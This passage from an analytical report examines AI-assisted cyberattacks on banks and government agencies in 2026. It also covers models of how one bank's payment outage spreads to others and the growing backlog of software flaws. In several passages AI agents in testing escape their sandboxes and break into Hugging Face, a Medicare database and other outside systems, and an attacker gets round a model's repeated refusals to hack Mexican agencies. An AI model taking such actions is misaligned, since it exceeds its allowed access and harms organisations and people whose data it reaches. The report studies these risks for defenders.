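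The test also goes no further than taking data from a database on a company's network. This resembles what happened in South Korea, where the intruders took customer records from support systems. The test provides little evidence of whether an AI agent could send a false payment that would pass a bank's own checks, and no evidence of whether it could get into a central settlement system. The Indian cases are better evidence on payments because the victims lost money, but it is less certain how much of the work AI agents did.

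Some real financial firms are weakly defended, however, so the difference between a simulation and reality can be small. The Korean regulator inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130, including missing security updates and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring.

### One person and nine Mexican agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data. The files related to up to 195 million people, according to the firm Gambit Security, whose investigation Crisanto and colleagues summarise. That is more people than live in Mexico, so the figure presumably includes duplicates or people who have died.

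The attacker used two commercial AI systems, made by Anthropic and OpenAI, for much of the technical work. The systems went through data from hundreds of servers, a job that would normally have taken a team of analysts, and shortened some tasks from days or weeks to hours. Gambit Security estimated that one of them carried out 75 per cent of the remote hacking.

A person still ran the operation and broke into several of the agencies by hand. Anthropic's system repeatedly responded with refusals or requests for proof that the attacker had permission, and the attacker had to get around each one. The intrusion was not fully autonomous by the definition used here, although AI did most of the work.

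The distinction may matter little to a bank under attack. One person reached nine institutions in under two months, more than a small gang working by hand could be expected to manage. The distinction matters more for how far such attacks can grow. As long as a person has to choose the victims, argue with the model and rescue failed attempts, that person's time limits how many attacks can run at once. The Indian and Korean reports suggest that this limit is loosening but do not show by how much.

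Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It rated 33 per cent of the people behind them as medium or high risk in the first half of that year and 56 per cent in the second half. The company takes this increase as a sign that AI is allowing less skilled people to attempt more serious attacks. It could also mean that skilled attackers had begun to use AI, or that the company had become better at catching them.

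### Break-ins that began at AI companies

In other cases the AI agents belonged to a developer, and no criminal was involved. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model by having it solve a set of hacking exercises. The agent instead escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to look for the solutions.

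Hugging Face reported that the agent had gained limited access to internal data and login details but had changed nothing on its public pages. Hugging Face also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events from the break-in, which took hours instead of days. OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards to see what the agent could do at its best. It had also given the agent a great deal of computing power, so an ordinary customer would not have had the same agent.

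In September, Australian officials disclosed that OpenAI's agents had also got into a database of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, which holds personal data on most of the population. Smalley reports that OpenAI took several weeks to tell the government and then wrote to a general public email address. An OpenAI executive apologised to the Australian parliament on 6 October, and the company now requires prompt notice to any organisation its agents break into. A delay of several weeks could do more harm at a bank, because the bank would keep making payments from records that the agent might have altered.

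India's CERT-In disclosed that some AI agents in testing had gone beyond their assigned tasks and entered computer systems without permission, The Hacker News reports. Adrian and colleagues describe a model that escaped a closed test and published details of its exploit. These cases show that an AI agent can enter or affect outside systems that nobody chose as a target.

In the Hugging Face incident, the agent was pursuing the task it had been given, by a route its developers had not intended. Crisanto and colleagues do not think this shows that models form malicious aims of their own. That is only partly reassuring for payment systems, because the difficulty of getting stolen money out would not deter such an agent. But the agent would have no reason to try to access a bank's systems unless something in its task led there, and the known cases did little lasting damage.

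### Old weaknesses and the charge of alarmism

Many security specialists think that AI gets too much of the blame. Weak authentication and unpatched known flaws remain the main causes of break-ins, and AI mostly reduces the time and effort needed to exploit them. Gambit Security concluded that standard controls could have dealt with many of the weaknesses in Mexico. In South Korea, the regulator's secretary general complained that firms were "still failing to meet basic security requirements" after repeated warnings. A bank that has neglected basic security also has a motive to blame AI, since that is less embarrassing than admitting it failed to install an update.

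AI could still have made a significant difference even if, as is probable, the sceptics are right about how most of these intruders got in. Firms have neglected updates for decades, partly protected by the fact that few people had the time and skill to find every vulnerable firm. If AI agents can search hundreds of firms at once, the same neglect is more dangerous. The repeat attacks in India fit both views. The attackers came back to firms whose repairs were incomplete, so complete repairs might have kept them out. But firms had to finish those repairs much faster than they were used to, and the time between discovery and attack was also shrinking.

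A second objection is that AI companies profit from fear of their products. Critics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview to draw attention to it. Crisanto and colleagues cite a count in which Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026 and OpenAI used it 30 times. Security companies such as CrowdStrike sell protection against the attacks they describe, so their figures deserve the same suspicion.

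This is a good reason to discount what developers say about their own models, but it does not explain the test results, because the British institute, a government body, ran the tests itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of the institute's hardest set of short hacking exercises and Mythos Preview solved 68.6 per cent, so OpenAI, which had talked about risk far less, had a model at least as good at them. OpenAI also gained nothing obvious from having to apologise to the Australian parliament.

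Some large financial institutions regard frontier models as a possible systemic threat, while others think their existing risk management can handle them. The many attacks of 2026 are compatible with either view because they did not test whether harm at one firm would spread to another.

### Harms observed and harms inferred

The theft of customer data is the best documented harm, with counts from the Korean regulator and the banks. Unauthorised payments in India are also well established. Two government agencies are the main source for the claim that AI agents did much of the work there, and they have seen the evidence but published little of it.

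Some of the attackers in India also altered business records so that false payments would pass as genuine, or deleted transaction records afterwards to hide what they had done. The reports of these cases do not suggest that other banks had relied on the altered records. This tampering was much less serious than false balances at a central bank would be, but it shows that attackers who break into a financial firm can change its records as well as take its money.

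None of the Korean or Indian reports describes more serious harm, such as an AI agent stopping a large bank's payments or entering a central settlement system. That an agent could do this is still an inference from the test results and from what is known about human attackers, and the tests did not include defenders trying to stop it.

There is somewhat more evidence that many outages could happen at once. In South Korea, 16 firms reported break-ins within about two weeks. If the intruders had shut down systems instead of copying data, several banks might have had trouble making payments at the same time, although the intruders entered support systems, not the ones that make payments. In mid-October the regulator was still investigating whether one group was behind all 16 break-ins. If so, a single operator has already reached, in about two weeks, as many financial firms as it would take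 to cause trouble well beyond any one of them. If several groups were responsible, the attacks are better evidence of how many attackers now have the means to break in than of what one attacker can do.

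## How one bank's failure to pay drains the others

How badly one bank's failure to pay hurts the others depends on how much of their incoming money comes from that bank. Economists can estimate this because central banks record every payment they settle. The economists take the records from a real day, remove the payments that one bank sent, and work out which other banks would have run short.

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) estimates that if one of the five most active American banks could not send payments for a day, other banks holding about a third of the sector's assets would end that day with unusually low balances. Researchers have since applied the paper's method in other countries. A real attack on a supplier to American banks did far less harm, because the banks it hit were smaller and their staff found other ways to pay.

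### One day without one bank's payments

The study, written when all its authors were at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used the payments that settled on Fedwire in 2018 and each bank's reserves, meaning its balance at the Federal Reserve, at the end of each day. Banks sent an average of $2.85 trillion a day that year. The study measured the damage among institutions with known total assets, which made up only about half of the participants but about three quarters of the payments by value.

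In each simulation, an attack stops one bank from sending anything for a whole day. The bank still receives money, because Fedwire needs only the sender's request. Every other bank makes the same payments as it really did on that day. Its closing balance is then

r′ = r − p

where r is the balance it really had at the close and p is the amount that the attacked bank really paid it that day. The authors repeated this for each of the five most active banks on every day that Fedwire was open in 2018.

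A bank that stops paying drains the others just as much whether it has lost its connection or no longer trusts its own records.

### What counts as an impaired bank

A low balance is a problem only for a bank that needs the money, and outsiders cannot see how much a bank thinks it needs. The authors therefore judged each bank by its own habits. They set its threshold, b, at

b = m − 2σ

where m is its average closing balance over the previous 30 days and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much that balance usually varies. A bank is impaired if r′ is below b.

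A bank that usually closes the day with $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $1 billion, has an impairment threshold of $8 billion. If the attacked bank fails to send it an expected $3 billion, it closes with $7 billion and counts as impaired, although $7 billion may be plenty for the next morning. Impairment is therefore a sign of strain, and many impaired banks could keep paying, so "a third of the banking system impaired" does not mean that a third of the banking system is unable to pay.

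The simplest measure of the damage is the number of impaired banks divided by the number of all banks. Because banks differ so much in size, the authors also calculated a weighted share:

W = (total assets of the impaired banks) ÷ (total assets of all banks)

The two measures differ widely. An attack on one of the five most active banks impaired about 6 per cent of institutions on average, but these included some of the largest. Much of the damage passed from one of the top five to another.

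The journal version of *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022) puts the average weighted share at 31 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in the 2021 revision of the working paper. The figures most likely differ because the higher one includes the attacked bank itself. *Implications of Cyber Risk for Financial Stability* (Brando, Kotidis and colleagues, 2022), a Federal Reserve note that shares two of the paper's three authors, describes the 31 per cent as excluding that bank. The data behind the note's chart give an average of 37 per cent with the attacked bank and 31 per cent without it (Federal Reserve, *Implications of Cyber Risk for Financial Stability, Accessible Data*, 2022).

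In the working paper, Eisenbach and colleagues describe the 38 per cent as leaving out the attacked bank too. But they later put that measure at "more than 30 percent" for the first day, which would be an odd way to describe 38. The lower figure is better for measuring harm to other banks.

The share varied widely around both averages. Counting the attacked bank, it averaged between 22 and 55 per cent, depending on which of the five banks stopped paying. On the worst days of the year, the share was close to half even without that bank.

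### An example with four banks

In a hypothetical system of four banks, bank A normally pays B, C and D as much each day as they pay A, so every bank ends the day with the balance it started with. If one day A can receive payments but not send them, money drains from the other banks as they keep paying A.

Banks B, C and D open with balances of 45, 50 and 30. They pay bank A 40, 30 and 10 as usual, but A pays them nothing, so they end with 5, 20 and 20 and A holds the other 80. If a bank is impaired when it has less than half its opening balance, the thresholds are 22.5, 25 and 15, so B and C are impaired and D is not. If B has assets of 300, C of 200 and D of 100, the two impaired banks hold five sixths of the three banks' combined assets.

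B needs 17.5 and C needs 5 to get back to their thresholds, a total shortfall of 22.5. Eisenbach and colleagues measured the system's shortfall the same way and found that it averaged $122 billion after one day.

So far every bank except A has made all its payments. But D and B also normally pay each other 15 during the day, and D and C pay each other 10. If B and C worry about their low balances and hold back what they owe D, D receives nothing from anyone. It still owes 10 to A, 15 to B and 10 to C. That totals 35, and D's balance is 30, so it is 5 short.

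Suppose D pays B and C first and gives A the 5 it has left. B then closes with 20, C with 30 and D with nothing. Holding back payments has lifted C above its threshold again, but D is now impaired instead, so the number of impaired banks is still two. B, C and D, which nobody attacked, have now also failed to make payments worth 30 to each other or to A (15 from B, 10 from C and 5 from D).

A loan of 5 to D would let it pay A in full, but D would still close with nothing and owe 5. A loan of 20 would let it pay A and close at its threshold. Lending the 22.5 to B and C before they held back their payments would be better, because they would then have paid D and D would have needed no loan. The three banks can't raise that money among themselves without leaving one of them short, so it has to come from someone else, most obviously the central bank.

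The banks could also stop paying A. If all three stop halfway, A takes in 40 instead of 80, and the three banks end with 25, 35 and 25. None is impaired, so B and C have no reason to hold anything back from D. But A's customers have to wait for the other 40.

| What the other banks do | B ends with | C ends with | D ends with | Impaired, apart from A | Payments missed, apart from A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
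| All keep paying | 5 | 20 | 20 | B, C | 0 |
| B and C hold back from D | 20 | 30 | 0 | B, D | 30 |
| The same, but D borrows 5 | 20 | 30 | 0, and owes 5 | B, D | 25 |
| All three stop paying A halfway | 25 | 35 | 25 | None | 40 |

Stopping early looks like the best choice, but the banks first have to know A is in trouble. At ten in the morning, a bank that has lost its connection looks much like one that is waiting until the afternoon to pay.

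### Liquidity hoarding

What B and C did to D is liquidity hoarding: they held back payments to keep their own balances safe. In a second version of their model, Eisenbach and colleagues let banks react in this way. For every minute of the day they calculated

g = (paid out so far) − (received so far)

for each bank. If g reached the highest level that the bank had run up at any moment of 2018, the bank stopped paying everyone for the rest of the day. Banks that were waiting for its payments then came closer to their own limits. The number of hoarding banks grew through the day, and fastest in the afternoon, when banks normally send more.

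Hoarding deprives other banks of incoming payments, but it also makes the hoarding bank less likely to run short. In the simulations these two effects nearly cancelled out, as they did in the four-bank example, and hoarding raised the impact on other banks by only about 1 per cent.

But banks that hoarded withheld payments worth an average of 0.75 times daily GDP, on top of what the attacked bank failed to send. According to the journal version, forgone payments can exceed 2.5 times daily GDP.

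A sum of 2.5 times daily GDP is only about 7 per cent of what Fedwire moves on a normal day, so the comparison with GDP makes it sound larger than it is. The United States produced about $82 billion for each day that Fedwire was open in 2018, which puts the sum at about $200 billion.

Two hundred billion dollars in missed payments would still be serious. Most of that sum would be payments between banks, such as loans and the money for securities trades. Eisenbach and colleagues note that this could make the harm smaller or larger than one would expect from the total. Large payments between a few banks are easier to offset against each other or send by a backup route than thousands of customers' payments, but each may support a lot of other business.

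A bank in the model starts hoarding only when it reaches its worst deficit of the year, though a nervous treasurer would probably act much sooner. It then stops paying every other bank, including healthy ones that need the money, whereas a real bank could hold back a few large payments or only those to the attacked bank. The paper also points out that an attacker could announce the attack, and then even banks that had missed no payments might start to hoard.

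### A real attack on a supplier

Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, studied the effects of a cyberattack that took a technology supplier offline for several days. More than 50 banks and other institutions used this supplier to send their Fedwire payments. When the supplier discovered the intruder, it disconnected its own servers to limit the damage, which cut off its clients. The two economists, who worked at the Federal Reserve, had confidential records of payments and loans, and they do not disclose the supplier's name or the date of the attack.

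Kotidis and Schreft compared the supplier's clients with banks that did not use it. For payments to the same receiving bank on the same day, they measured how much each group's payments had changed since the same weekday a week earlier. Payments rise and fall for many reasons, so the change in clients' payments alone would not isolate the attack's effect. Comparing the two groups removes anything that affected both, such as a busy settlement date.

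On the first day, the supplier's clients sent 33 per cent fewer payments than the other banks, and 46 per cent less by value. The gap in value narrowed to 20 per cent in the middle of the attack and 18 per cent on the last day. By then the supplier had restored service to some clients. For those still without it, the gap in value was about as large as on the first day.

This hardly affected the payment system as a whole. The clients were fairly large banks, but none was among the very large ones that dominate Fedwire, and together they normally sent 0.7 per cent of its value. The attack held up 46 per cent of that on the first day, according to a statistical estimate, or 0.32 per cent of all Fedwire payments by value. The clients' total payments fell further, by 72 per cent compared with a week earlier, and using that figure instead gives about 0.5 per cent.

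The clients could still make some payments because they could enter them by hand on a website or, as a last resort, phone the Federal Reserve, which usually takes no more than three payments per call. Both methods require staff who have prior authorisation and can prove their identity, and many banks were slow to switch. On a normal day 93 per cent of the clients would have sent at least one payment, but on the first day of the attack only 74 per cent did. They sent their largest payments first, so the total value of payments fell less sharply than the number.

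### How the shock reached other banks

The attack confirmed the model's central idea that money piles up at a bank that cannot pay. The clients' reserves rose 16 per cent relative to other banks' because everyone else kept paying them.

Other banks received less money as a result. About 60 per cent of receiving banks normally got some payments from the supplier's clients, and on average these made up 15 per cent of their incoming payments. For each extra percentage point of this share, a bank's incoming payments fell by about 0.7 per cent on the first day, so a bank with the average exposure would have received about a tenth less than usual. The effect halved in the following days and had faded by the last.

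How these banks made up the shortfall depended on their size. Small banks were more likely to borrow from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing lending facility for banks, especially if they had few reserves. Among large banks, those of middling size borrowed more from other lenders in the market, while the very largest ran down their reserves. Borrowing and running down reserves both cost money, so Kotidis and Schreft conclude that the shortfall was more than a statistical blip.

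Longer hours also helped. Fedwire normally settles its last payments by 6:30 p.m., but the Federal Reserve agreed to keep it open into the evening. The clients sent 13 per cent of their first day's value after the usual close. Without those payments, the first-day gap in value would have been 51 per cent instead of 46. Banks that had been waiting for the clients' money also sent payments in the evening, perhaps because they had spent part of the day arranging loans. Their own payments fell measurably during normal hours on the first day, but with the evening included, the fall is slightly too small to distinguish from chance. Kotidis and Schreft found no sign that the trouble spread to a third group of banks.

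Kotidis and Schreft found in the 2023 version of their study that a client's size made little difference to how much it managed to send, but in the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025 they report that large banks coped better. The main results are the same in both versions.

### Why the model and the attack differ so much

In the model, one bank's failure to pay can strain banks with nearly a third of the sector's assets, yet more than 50 real banks in trouble at once caused no wider disruption. The difference is mostly due to the banks' size. Each of the five most active banks sends roughly a tenth of Fedwire's value, about 14 times as much as all the supplier's clients together.

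People's responses account for the rest. In the model, the attacked bank sends nothing, and nobody borrows, reroutes payments or works late. In the real attack, the clients' workarounds and the supplier's repairs cut the loss by more than half. One of the five giant banks would presumably also have backup routes, and better-rehearsed ones. But entering payments by hand might replace only a small part of the almost $300 billion such a bank normally sends each day.

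The real attack is good evidence of how the harm spreads and what contains it, but the banks involved were too small to show how bad the harm could get. Other banks showed little sign of hoarding, but they had little reason to hoard with only a tenth of their incoming payments missing. The model's estimate for a giant bank remains untested.

### Simulations in Europe

*Using Simulations for Cyber Stress Testing Exercises* (Khiaonarong, Korpinen and Islam, 2025) describes a similar exercise, run for the IMF with Finnish data. It simulated attacks on a major bank, on a supplier shared by several banks, and on the payment system itself. The risk of banks ending the day short of money was highest when the attack hit a major bank, or hit several banks through their supplier.

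An attack on the central system did less damage by that measure, because a payment system can queue payments and offset them against each other once it is running again. A bank that stays down keeps holding the money it has received. Khiaonarong and colleagues add that longer or more severe attacks could have worse results.

*A liquidity black hole* (2025), by Heijmans and van der Woerd, economists at the Dutch central bank, examines how quickly anyone could notice that a euro-area bank had stopped paying. It looks in TARGET2, the predecessor of T2, for banks whose payments had stopped, and rates the danger by its effect on liquidity, on the system and on the banks waiting for money.

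Heijmans and van der Woerd found that an operator could detect a large bank's outage within 10 minutes, while a small bank's might take more than 30. Large banks need the faster detection because their outages can reach the study's high-risk level within half an hour, while a small bank's outage rarely reaches it. In the four-bank example, the outcome depended on whether B, C and D stopped paying A in time. According to the study, they might have about 20 minutes between the first reliable sign of trouble and serious danger. That is enough time for an automatic alert, but tight if several people have to agree before a bank stops paying one of its largest counterparties.

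These results are for the old system. According to ECB slides, the Eurosystem (the ECB and the euro area's national central banks) has worked with the Bank of Finland to adapt its simulator to T2. One scenario is a participant that can't send payments.

### Reserves and the length of the outage

Brando and colleagues report a smaller effect with 2020 data than with 2018 data, because banks had more reserves by then. The effect also depends on how much banks pay each other. When markets fell sharply at the start of the pandemic, payments jumped and a larger share of them went through the top five banks. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) estimate in *When It Rains, It Pours* that an attack in February or March 2020 would have had about 50 per cent more impact than one in the rest of that year. The estimated impact began to fall in the second week of March, as the Federal Reserve put large amounts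 of money into the system.

The model's definition of impairment understates how useful reserves are. The threshold is based on each bank's own recent balances, so a bank that has kept twice the reserves for months will also have a higher threshold. It can count as impaired while holding more money than it had on an ordinary day a year earlier. But the measure uses only closing balances, so it would miss a bank that ran out of money at noon and recovered by the evening.

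Even generous reserves run out when an outage lasts for days. When Eisenbach and colleagues extended the outage from one day to five, the share of assets at impaired banks, excluding the attacked bank, rose from just over 30 per cent to almost 60. By then the threshold for counting a bank as impaired hardly mattered, since 37 per cent of institutions would have had negative account balances. The shortfall grew from $122 billion to $1 trillion, and covering it would have meant expanding the Federal Reserve's balance sheet by more than a fifth. On 2020 data, they found a rise from $160 billion to about $1.5 trillion.

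The five-day figures show how much help banks would need if nobody changed anything. They are not a forecast, because other banks would be unlikely to keep paying billions a day to a bank that had sent nothing for days. The harm also grows every day in the model, whereas in the real attack the clients' payments recovered after the first day as staff got used to the other routes and the supplier repaired its systems.

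Which of these an AI-led attack would resemble depends largely on whether the backup routes survive. After the attack on the supplier, the clients' own systems still worked and their staff could still prove who they were. An intruder inside the banks might take away both. Kotidis and Schreft treat this as the case in which the clients send no payments at all, which would have doubled the disruption, though to only 0.7 per cent of Fedwire's value.

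### Many banks at once

AI agents that can attack many banks at once would not fit the model's assumption that trouble starts at one bank. But the number of banks they reach is a poor guide to the damage, because many banks send very little. The median bank on Fedwire sent less than $1 million a day in 2018, so a thousand such banks would together send about 0.03 per cent of the total value. If all of them stopped sending payments for a day, their customers would suffer, but other banks would barely notice the missing money.

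The danger is greater if the same counterparties depend on payments from these banks, because shocks that a bank could absorb one at a time can together exceed its reserves. In the four-bank example, D survives A's outage with 20. If only B fails, D loses 15 and closes with 15, exactly at its threshold. If A and B fail on the same day, D loses 25 and closes with 5. A bank that has checked only whether it could cope with losing any one counterparty may therefore be unprepared to lose two at once.

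Eisenbach and colleagues found the same effect with a reverse stress test, which starts from a failure and works back to the shocks that could cause it. They looked for groups of small American banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, whose missing payments would impair one of the five most active banks. Such a group existed on about 9 per cent of days in 2018, partly because the large bank was sometimes already near its threshold, and an impaired bank is again far from being unable to pay. But the result means that supervisors can't ignore small banks' security on the grounds that each is too small to matter. Disruption at a supplier shared by several larger banks could do more damage. When they simulated cutting off all of one such supplier's clients, the impaired banks held an average of 60 per cent of assets, apparently counting the clients themselves.

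Attacks on many banks would also weaken some of the things that limited the damage from the real attack. The supplier's clients all had the same fault, and everyone could learn where it was. If a dozen banks with different suppliers stopped sending payments within an hour, their counterparties would have to work out which had been attacked, which were hoarding cash and which were merely late. Until they did, they wouldn't know whom to stop paying, so the option of stopping early would be of little use. The Federal Reserve's staff would have to handle more phone calls, requests to confirm identities and loan applications, all on the same afternoon.

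Reserves would help just as much as before, since banks can pay bills with them no matter who caused the shortage. Hoarding is harder to predict, because the supplier's clients caused too little trouble for other banks to panic, and banks in the model react only to payments that have already failed to arrive. After reports that AI agents had broken into several banks at once, a treasurer might hold back payments even if every incoming payment had arrived, since nobody would know which bank would be next.

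## Shared software flaws and the race to fix them

Several banks are most likely to fail on the same day if they all depend on the same thing, such as a supplier that runs their systems or a program they have all installed. AI models now find flaws in widely used software much faster than people repair them, and attackers can exploit those flaws sooner than before.

### Twenty banks and one supplier

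Suppose each of 20 banks has a 2% chance of failing in a given month, and their failures have nothing to do with each other. The probability that exactly k of them fail is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to pick k banks out of 20. On average 0.4 banks fail per month. In two months out of three none does, and in most of the others only one does. Adding up the probabilities for five or more gives 0.0000386, or about once in 26,000 months, which is more than 2,000 years.

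Now suppose that all 20 banks depend on one supplier, which has a 2% chance of failing each month, and that every bank fails when it does. The average is still 0.4 bank failures per month, but on average no bank fails in 49 months out of 50, and all 20 fail together in the other one. Failures of five or more banks are about 500 times as common as before, yet a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference, because each bank's own risk is unchanged.

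Real banks are between these extremes, so the table adds two cases. In one, the banks are independent but each is twice as likely to fail. In the other, each bank's risk stays at 2%, but a quarter of it comes from a shared supplier.

| | Average failures per month | Any bank fails | Five or more fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 2% each | 0.4 | One month in 3 | Once in 26,000 months |
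| Independent, 4% each | 0.8 | More than half of months | Once in about 1,000 months |
| 2% each, a quarter of it shared | 0.4 | One month in 4 | Once in about 200 months |
| 2% each, all of it shared | 0.4 | One month in 50 | Once in 50 months |

Doubling every bank's own risk makes a large joint failure about 25 times as common. If the banks instead share a quarter of the original risk, it becomes about 130 times as common. The percentages are invented, but the comparison suggests that a central bank would worry less about AI that made single break-ins more frequent than about AI that made it easier to attack whatever the banks have in common.

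### C-Edge and CrowdStrike

India had a failure of this kind in 2024, after a ransomware attack on C-Edge Technologies, which ran banking systems for small lenders, most of them cooperative or rural banks. In a ransomware attack, the attackers lock a victim's files and demand money to release them. On 31 July, the National Payments Corporation of India cut C-Edge off from the retail payment systems that the corporation runs, and customers of nearly 300 banks could no longer use those systems. Reuters reported that these banks accounted for only about 0.5% of the country's payment volume. The corporation reconnected C-Edge the next day.

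That share is close to the 0.7% of Fedwire's value that the American supplier's clients normally sent in Kotidis and Schreft's study, and here too the attack had little effect on the payment system as a whole.

The largest failure of shared software so far was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, at airlines, hospitals, banks and other organisations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. The 500 largest American companies alone lost an estimated total of more than $5 billion.

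An intruder would have needed to break into thousands of companies to do the same. CrowdStrike could do it by mistake because its customers had given its software deep access to their computers and let it update itself, so that it could respond quickly to new attacks.

### Sharing a supplier and sharing a flaw

When a shared supplier goes down, its clients go down with it, and they recover together once it is repaired. C-Edge's clients did not have to fix anything themselves. But when a flaw is in software that each bank runs on its own computers, an attacker has to break into each bank separately, and each bank has to install the repair.

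This used to give banks some protection. Suppose 20 banks run the same flawed program and take 14 days to install the repair, and a gang needs four days to break into one bank. Working on one bank at a time, the gang can get into three before the repair is installed. An attacker with 20 AI agents, each no faster than the gang, can get into all 20 on the fourth day. Halving the repair time to a week would cut the gang's total from three banks to one, but the agents would still get into all 20.

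The example unrealistically assumes that every attempt succeeds, and breaking into a bank's systems doesn't necessarily stop its payments. But it shows how AI agents could make a shared flaw more like the failure of a shared supplier, with many banks failing at once.

Banks also don't always know which software they have in common. EU rules require most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that these registers may miss dependencies further down the chain, such as a free software component inside a supplier's product. Two banks with different suppliers may not learn that both products contain the same component until it fails.

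### From weeks to hours

The ESRB's note, published alongside its July 2026 warning, argues that defenders have lost most of the time they used to rely on. Someone who found a serious flaw would normally tell the software's maker in private and wait, often up to 90 days, before making it public. Even then, they often published only a demonstration that an attack was possible. Criminals still had to turn it into a working attack and adapt it to a particular company, which took skilled people days or weeks. Banks used that time to test and install the maker's repair, known as a patch.

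According to the ESRB, frontier models can reportedly go through this sequence in much less than a day, and the time between the first use of a flaw and its widespread use has shrunk from weeks to hours. Publishing a patch puts every customer that has not installed it in more danger, because the patch reveals which part of the program was faulty. The ESRB therefore expects periods in which attackers work out how to use a flaw before a bank can test and install the patch.

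The evidence for this is uneven. The ESRB acknowledges that there is little data on what the models do outside tests. Adrian and colleagues show that the average time between a flaw's publication and its first confirmed use has fallen steeply since 2018, so the decline began years before frontier models could do this work. The models also often fail. In a 2026 test that Crisanto and colleagues cite, the best model turned 17% of 898 known flaws into working attacks. That is still more than 150 flaws, and an attacker needs only one that is present in the target's software.

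Banks and other companies were already slow to repair software flaws. In 2025, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws listed by the American cybersecurity agency, down from 38% the year before, according to figures from the telecoms company Verizon reported by Crisanto and colleagues. Attackers got in through unrepaired flaws in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied, and through stolen passwords and similar credentials in 13%. Flaws had never before been the most common way in.

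### When the repair causes the outage

Banks test patches before installing them because a patch can itself stop a system from working. This testing takes time, which limits how quickly banks can fix flaws.

Suppose a bank needs five days to test a patch, and installing it untested carries a 1% risk of an outage. If attackers have a 0.2% chance per day of getting in through the flaw, waiting five days carries about a 1% risk of a break-in. If a break-in would do as much harm as an outage, the two options are about equally good. If AI raises the attackers' chance to 1% per day, the risk from waiting rises to nearly 5%, and the bank should install the patch untested.

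That works for a single patch, but a bank that installed ten untested patches a month would have an almost 10% chance of causing at least one outage itself. The ESRB expects more frequent and hurried changes to critical systems to lead to more outages and reversed updates. A bank can instead fix the most severe flaws first, as most do now, but attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious one, and AI models are good at finding such combinations.

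Installing patches quickly can also make many banks fail at once. If 20 banks install a faulty patch within an hour of its publication, they all go down, as CrowdStrike's customers did. When banks take different amounts of time to test a patch, the first to install it discovers the fault and the others hear about it. A bank can reduce the danger by updating a few machines first and the rest some hours later, which takes much less time than full testing. This is harder for a central settlement system, which has only a few machines and may need all of them.

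AI can both find flaws and write patches for them, but its patches need checking too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two frontier models repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few patches passed. Some closed only part of the flaw, and others satisfied the tests without removing the cause.

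The sample was only six flaws, the researchers chose difficult ones, and both companies have since released stronger models. But the kind of failure matters for payments, because a patch that slightly changes how a program handles a transaction could corrupt records for some time before anyone noticed, whereas a crash is easy to notice.

### The backlog

People and AI models are reporting many more software flaws. Aldasoro and colleagues counted the critical ones (those scoring at least 9 out of 10 for severity) in the American government's public database. The number rose from about seven a day in 2018–21 to ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. Part of the increase is because there is more software and more people are searching it for flaws.

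The best public record of what happens to flaws that AI finds is the one that Anthropic (2026) keeps for open-source software, which anyone may use and inspect. Much of this software is also part of commercial products, including those that banks buy. The figures are for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
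| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Repaired by them | 629 |

The maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some reports were only days old, so the share will rise. A flaw counts as repaired in this table once the maintainers have published a patch, but a bank that uses the software is still at risk until it or its supplier installs the patch.

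VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted far fewer repairs in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found 217, only 15 of them since early September, while the number of possible flaws had grown by almost 12,000. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two counts in *Glasswing* and found that the 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public list, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, but the backlog is large on either count.

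The danger from the unrepaired flaws is less certain. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the flaws they checked, but they count a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers see no need to repair it. They also checked only about a sixth of the total.

Maintainers' experiences differ. The curl project, whose data-transfer program is built into a vast number of products, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six as minor, according to VulnCheck. In *Myths in R2Land* (2026), by contrast, the maintainer of the analysis tool radare2, who writes as pancake, describes receiving 372 reports in one night. Pancake found no false alarms among them, but maintains more than a million lines of code almost alone and as a hobby.

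Attackers are known to have used few of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to the company and knew of attacks using two of them. The low count is reassuring for published flaws, most of which have a patch. But attacks using the thousands of flaws that are still secret could go uncounted, because an attacker who found one independently would have no reason to announce it.

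Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human work of checking findings, reporting them and writing patches. Its staff and partners have confirmed flaws that they have not yet had time to report. Money is part of the reason. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that a bank that pays to find a flaw in shared code bears the whole cost, while other users get most of the benefit. Each bank therefore spends less on this than would be good for banks collectively.

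### Cryptography as a shared dependency

One of the flaws on Anthropic's list was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Anthropic reported in May that the flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website belongs to a bank. The maintainers have since fixed it. The flaw was a mistake in one program, whereas a weakness in the underlying mathematics would affect every program that relied on it.

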